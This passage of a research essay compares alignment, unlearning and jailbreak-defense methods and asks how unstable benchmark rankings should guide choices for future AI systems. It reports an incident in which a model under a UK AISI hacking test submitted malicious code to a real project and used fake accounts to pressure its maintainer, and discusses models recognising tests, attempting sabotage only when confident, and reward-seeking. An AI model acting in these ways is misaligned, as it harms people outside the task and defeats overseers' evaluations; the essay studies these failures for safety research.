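| CA | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| FMN | 45.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% | 69.9% |
| SEOT | 23.3% | 95.6% | 82.7% | 67.2% |

Tau between the first column and the average is exactly zero. UCE removes objects best but has the worst average, much as GradDiff drops from first to last on TOFU when the score includes privacy. The choice of score therefore seems to matter for image generators too, even though the text and image rankings can't be compared. SalUn leads on the average by 13 points, so moderate changes in the weights would not remove its lead, but a broader test might. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion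 Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) argues that researchers should also check concepts outside the benchmark, because a method can preserve the objects and styles it is meant to keep and still damage everything else.

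## What unstable rankings imply for choosing methods for future systems

A developer planning a system two years ahead has to expect several changes at once, such as a larger base model, new kinds of input and new attacks. No published ranking covers that combination, so the developer needs another way to choose. The main options are to retest the methods on the target model, choose one that is never far behind the best, use the simplest, extrapolate trends, combine several layers of protection, or work out from theory what each kind of training selects for. Timing limits these options, because a company can swap an input filter the day before release but has to choose its pretraining data before there is any model to test.

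### Testing again on the target model

Li advises developers to rerun the comparison on the model they will actually use. This avoids assuming that results from other models carry over, which they sometimes don't. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model's behavior well beyond the training tasks. They succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect their synthetic data was too weak for those models and newer models had less room to improve. They also used one learning rate for every run, so poor tuning may have contributed.

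The main objection is the amount of compute required. Training with eight methods to the end takes eight full runs, before any tuning. A developer could instead stop the six weakest after 30% of training and finish only two, which takes the equivalent of 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.8 full runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings were already in roughly their final order after 30% of training. Early rankings may be less reliable for different methods than for settings of one method, because the training curves of different methods can cross late.

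Automation may further reduce the effort of testing methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search the literature, propose a training method and test it in runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU. Across ten kinds of failure, the agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. The methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for anyone who has to test on small models, although a method that still works on a larger model can rank lower there.

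The method that wins a retest may also owe its lead to luck. Suppose eight methods are equally good and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the eight scores will, on average, be about 2.8 points above the methods' true average. A developer should therefore run the winner again with a new seed before trusting its lead.

### A method that is never far behind

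When retesting is impossible, a cautious developer can choose the method whose largest shortfall across setups is smallest, a rule that decision theorists call minimax regret. A method's shortfall in a setup is the best score in that setup minus the method's own score. The table applies this rule to the five methods that Li used with fixed training data at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The last column repeats the calculation with flexible marking of the answers.

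| Method | Shortfall at 1.5B | Shortfall at 7B | Largest | Largest, flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| KTO | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| SimPO | 15.7 | 0 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

IPO is the cautious choice under both marking rules, though it wins at neither model size. A developer who used the 1.5-billion-parameter winner at 7 billion would lose 9.4 points, and one who used the 7-billion winner at 1.5 billion would lose 15.7. But IPO's advantage over DPO under strict marking is only 0.8 points, little more than the 0.6-point standard deviation across DPO's runs at 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has measured how much results vary between seeds at 7 billion.

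Above all, the rule assumes that the future system will resemble the ones already tested. It protects against the worst of two known cases, and a 500-billion-parameter model may be like neither. Even if the future model is sure to behave like one of the two sizes, the choice of method should depend on which is more likely. If q is the probability that it behaves like the 7B model, the expected shortfalls are 9.4q for SFT, 2.1 + 2.4q for IPO, 5.3 − 3.3q for DPO and 15.7(1 − q) for SimPO. SFT is the best choice while q is below about 30%, IPO up to about 56%, DPO up to about 84%, and SimPO beyond that. Someone who expects future models to be much more like the larger one therefore has little reason to choose IPO.

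The rule's choice can also depend on methods that nobody intends to use. SFT used different training data from the other four methods, so it could reasonably be left out. Without SFT, IPO has the best score at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's largest shortfall drops to 3.2 points, and DPO becomes the cautious choice.

IPO looks safe in one other study but not in another. In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, its largest shortfall over the five setups was 1.2 points, the smallest of eight methods, though it again won none of them. SimPO at 1.3 and DPO at 1.5 were nearly tied with it. But in the 17-way comparison by Spangher and colleagues, an online version of IPO won only 51% of its dialogue comparisons, 18 points fewer than DPO. A developer who had seen only the first two studies would have thought IPO very safe. Adding setups can increase a method's largest shortfall but never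 reduce it, so a method tested in few setups can look safer than it is.

### The simplest method

DPO never trails by much in these three studies, and many developers would choose it anyway for its simplicity. If tuned methods barely differ, the effort of adopting a new one is better spent on data and tuning. An established method also has well-tested code and known failure modes. For preference optimization, staying with the established method is good advice, since none of the 19 variants Li tested was significantly better than DPO.

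The advice to use the simplest method works poorly where methods differ greatly in performance. Gradient ascent is about the simplest unlearning method, and it broke nearly every run of the agents that Yu and colleagues tested. A perplexity filter is among the simplest jailbreak defenses, and it does almost nothing against attacks written in ordinary language. Even in Li's table, SFT is simpler than DPO but has the second-largest shortfall. The advice is suited to choosing among the top methods when they perform about equally well, so a developer first has to know which methods those are.

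It can also be unclear which method is simplest. SimPO needs no reference model, which saves memory, but it has two parameters of its own to tune, while DPO has one. Which is simpler may depend on whether a team is shorter of hardware or of time.

### How many setups a ranking needs

Identifying the top group requires results from more than one setup. The best estimate of how many setups are needed comes from anomaly detection, which means finding unusual records such as fraudulent payments. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* ranked seven algorithms using 690 datasets, with each dataset roughly comparable to a setup for alignment methods. Klüttermann and colleagues varied the datasets, the score, the hyperparameters and the seeds one at a time, with 100 random choices of each. They measured rank instability as the standard deviation of an algorithm's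 rank, averaged over the algorithms.

The instability was about 0.34 places, while the average ranks of the best and worst algorithms were only 1.51 places apart. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, neighbors in an evenly spaced ranking would swap about 30% of the time, and the best and worst about once in a thousand times. Using around 200 datasets lowers the instability to 0.2 places, but neighbors would still swap about 19% of the time. Beyond 200 datasets, adding more helps less and less, because other sources of variation, such as the hyperparameters, remain.

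Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, but that figure applies to algorithms that run quickly. No one could train several language models 200 times each for every ranking. Their advice for limited budgets carries over more easily. They found that adding more varied datasets improves a ranking more than adding seeds or closely related scores.

The sample size needed for a reliable ranking also depends on the methods being compared. Zhan and colleagues compared ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty and found no single sample size that was always enough. On data about buildings' energy efficiency, Monte Carlo dropout was almost certainly better than an ensemble of networks when both had 50 training examples, and almost certainly worse when both had 200. On data about concrete strength, it was still unclear at 500 examples which of the two was better.

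In place of a fixed number, they propose calculating the smallest true gap that would probably keep its sign in a new experiment. With an 80% chance as the standard, this minimum detectable difference is

$$\mathrm{MDD} = 0.84\,\sqrt{V + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

where V is the remaining uncertainty about the average gap, and the other two terms are the variances of the two methods' scores in a new experiment. The same check works for setups. Take the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 2 points for the interaction and 1 point for seed noise, so that each method's variance is 5. If the average gap comes from five setups, V is 10/5 = 2, and the MDD is 0.84 × √12, or 2.9 points. A developer with those results should treat any lead below about three points as a tie.

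Larger gaps between methods take far fewer setups to detect. With the same variances, the usual sample-size formula gives four setups for a five-point gap and one for a ten-point gap. A single setup gives no way to check the variances, so two or three would be wiser. Most research groups can therefore run enough setups to separate good methods from terrible ones, but not enough to rank the good ones.

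### Borrowing from the most similar model

A developer who can't tune a defense on a new model could borrow one from an older model that behaves like it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this on 82 models from 24 providers. They sent the same m prompts to every model and used a separate program to turn each response into a vector. The distance between models i and j is

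$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert,$$

where μ is the table of a model's average response vectors, with one row per prompt. Two models are close if they tend to give similar answers, whoever built them.

The defense was a single example of a harmful request and its refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 development models, Helm and colleagues tested 220 candidate examples against 99 attacks and kept the one that left the lowest attack success rate. They then gave other models the example chosen for their nearest neighbor among the development models.

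On the 30 models where the comparison was possible, the defense chosen on the neighboring model cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defense chosen on another model from the same provider. Surprisingly, the same-provider defense did no better than one chosen on a random development model. Three well-chosen development models gave at least 93% of the benefit of all 23, though Helm and colleagues could check this on only 15 models.

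The figures above come from a phrase-based judge, and the advantage is smaller under a better one. When a language model judged the answers, the nearest neighbor's defense cut attack success by 22.1 points, compared with 21.2 for the same-provider defense.

The defense is also crude. With their own best example, the development models answered only 41% of harmless prompts, down from 73%, as measured by the phrase-based judge. Helm and colleagues found that the loss of harmless answers roughly matched the reduction in harmful ones, so the example seems to have made models refuse more prompts of both kinds. The experiment covers only this kind of defense, so it doesn't show whether a nearest neighbor would also help in choosing between a filter and a training method.

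For future systems, the distance between models may be more useful than the defense. Defenses borrowed from another model worked less well the further apart the two models were, so a large distance between a new model and every tested one would be a sign that old results are unlikely to apply. Measuring the distance takes little compute, and harmless prompts worked about as well for this as a typical category of harmful ones, but it requires a working version of the new model.

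### Extrapolating trends

Extrapolation is attractive to a developer planning ahead because it can be done before the new model exists, but Li's results show how it can mislead. SimPO trailed the best method by 8.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 15.7 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 3 billion, then ranked first at 7 billion, which no sensible trend through the earlier numbers would have predicted. Fixed settings and strict marking probably caused part of that reversal, but a developer extrapolating from somebody else's small experiments would have the same problems in the data.

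Predictions are safer within one training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main part of the change in a model's weights during reinforcement learning follows a nearly straight line, across 13 models and 10 algorithms. Predicting the final weights from an early stretch of training sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept over 96% of reasoning performance. This is accurate enough to spot a poor method early but may not be enough to rank good ones, since losing 4% of a score of 80 is a drop of 3.2 points, more than the gap between many tuned methods. The 96% figure is also for reasoning performance, which is easier to measure than safety.

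### Combining layers

A developer who combines several protections doesn't need to know which one is best. If one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%, and their failures are independent, only 6% get past both. If every attack that gets past the first layer also gets past the second, the pair still misses 20%. Layers should therefore fail on different attacks, as the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 did.

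Combining filters also blocks more harmless requests. Three filters that each block 3% of them would together block almost 9% if their mistakes were independent. Run-time layers are at least easy to add and remove. Training methods all change the same weights, so a later one can undo the effects of an earlier one, much as plain fine-tuning broke the Llama agent in *K-Bench*.

Combining several layers of defense is a sensible hedge when rankings are uncertain, but it gives less protection against a weakness that all the layers share. For example, three filters built from one language model may all miss the same new attack. The calculation that makes layering look so good assumes that the layers fail independently, which is hard to verify in advance because it depends on attacks that nobody has written yet.

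### Failures that tests may miss

All five policies above use test scores. A critic can object that future systems can't be tested before they exist, that they may recognize when they are being tested, and that the most serious failures may be ones no benchmark measures.

An incident in July 2026 gives the objection some support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could hack into a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people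 or organizations. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, and a score for that task alone would not have measured how the model treated people outside the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though less often. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed they were being tested.

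Test recognition could reverse a ranking. Suppose a model recognizes a share d of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise misbehaves at rate f. Its measured failure rate is then f(1 − d). If method A gives f = 10% and d = 80%, and method B gives f = 5% and d = 20%, A scores 2% and B scores 4%. A ranks first although its model misbehaves twice as often in real use. The order would be correct if d were the same for both methods, so the risk comes from methods that change how well a model recognizes tests or how much its behavior changes when it does.

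In the Mythos 5 case, however, the model behaved badly while believing it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nobody real is involved may act worse in a test than it would in use. Recognizing a test can therefore bias a model's score in either direction, and the developer usually won't know which.

Rare failures are hard to detect even if the model never suspects it is being tested. When a model fails in none of n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Two methods that both show no failures on a 500-question benchmark are tied, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other in use. A careful model's failures may also not be random. In a separate case study, UK AISI warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when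 confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this.

### Ruling out bad methods

Even unstable rankings may still help researchers identify methods to avoid. In the anomaly-detection study, five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of settings. Of the other two, one came first in only one of 1,016 settings and the other in none. A researcher could make almost any reasonable algorithm look best by trying up to eight random settings, but not a bad one.

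Unlearning results provide similar evidence. In *K-Bench*, GradDiff and gradient ascent were the bottom two of five simple methods on all three base models. If the rankings were random, the same two methods would finish at the bottom on all three models only 1% of the time.

Test recognition is also less of a problem for this use of rankings. If a model may have noticed that it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence, but its bad behavior is stronger evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as an important sign of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers can therefore trust the bottom of a safety ranking more than the top.

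One bad result isn't enough to discard a method. FLAT came first on Llama but broke the agent on two other models, and ORPO's collapse on a small Llama model probably came from its learning rate. It makes more sense to rule out a method that fails in several setups after a fair attempt at tuning. The score also has to measure the right thing, since a count of openly discussed shortcuts would have ruled out the more honest version of Google's model.

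The critic's main worry also remains. Even after we rule out the methods that fail today's tests, the results give us no reason to think any remaining method is better than the others at avoiding failures the tests don't measure.

### Predicting what training selects for

Theory might help with those failures. If researchers understood why training makes some behaviors more common, they could compare methods by the behaviors they encourage, before a dangerous one appears in any test. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is the most developed attempt at such a theory. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A trait can be anything a researcher can identify in a model's output, such as flattery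 or an attempt to game the grader. The aim is to find what causes a bad trait and change the training accordingly.

A related paper shows the basic idea. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where z is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling, and bars denote averages. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, that w equals the reward, and that flattering answers earn 0.7 on average while others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, so one round of training raises the share of flattering answers by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 points. Nobody rewarded flattery as such. It spread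 because it went along with something that the grader liked.

The paper's first experiment used a simple table of probabilities instead of a language model. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the experimenters varied the correlation between that quality and a separate trait. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, closely following the equation. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with. A language model is harder to predict because training on one answer also changes its answers to other prompts, so later experiments test the equation on small language models.

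The same arithmetic suggests one reason why a method's effect depends on the base model. In the flattery example, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. A model that starts with 20% flattering answers reaches 50% after about four rounds, while one that starts with 1% takes about fourteen. After five rounds, the same method would look harmful on the first model and almost harmless on the second. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies this dependence on the starting model and describes it as the rich getting richer.

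Theory can also predict a reversal that small experiments would miss. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader wants and supply it (reward-seeking). *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Suppose that reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than a good habit specific to each task, and that every successful update multiplies both by 1.1. After 100 updates on a single task, both have grown equally, so reward-seeking is still a thousand times rarer. If the updates are spread over ten tasks, each habit gets only ten, while reward-seeking gets all 100 and ends up about five times as common as each habit. A training method could therefore look safe in a narrow experiment and produce a reward-seeker when a company uses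 it on thousands of tasks.

Tests on real models have given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. Each version was taught that its grader preferred one thing and that users or developers preferred another, then tested to see which preference it followed. Later versions acted more in line with the grader's preference. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

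Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, and if so, theory would predict a weaker effect. But such explanations are easy to find after a failed replication, and this one would be more convincing if the framework had predicted the size of the effect in advance. The equation also requires the covariance between trait and reward, which changes as the model learns and which researchers can measure only for traits they know how to detect. For now, theory is more useful for deciding what to measure on a new model than for choosing a method.
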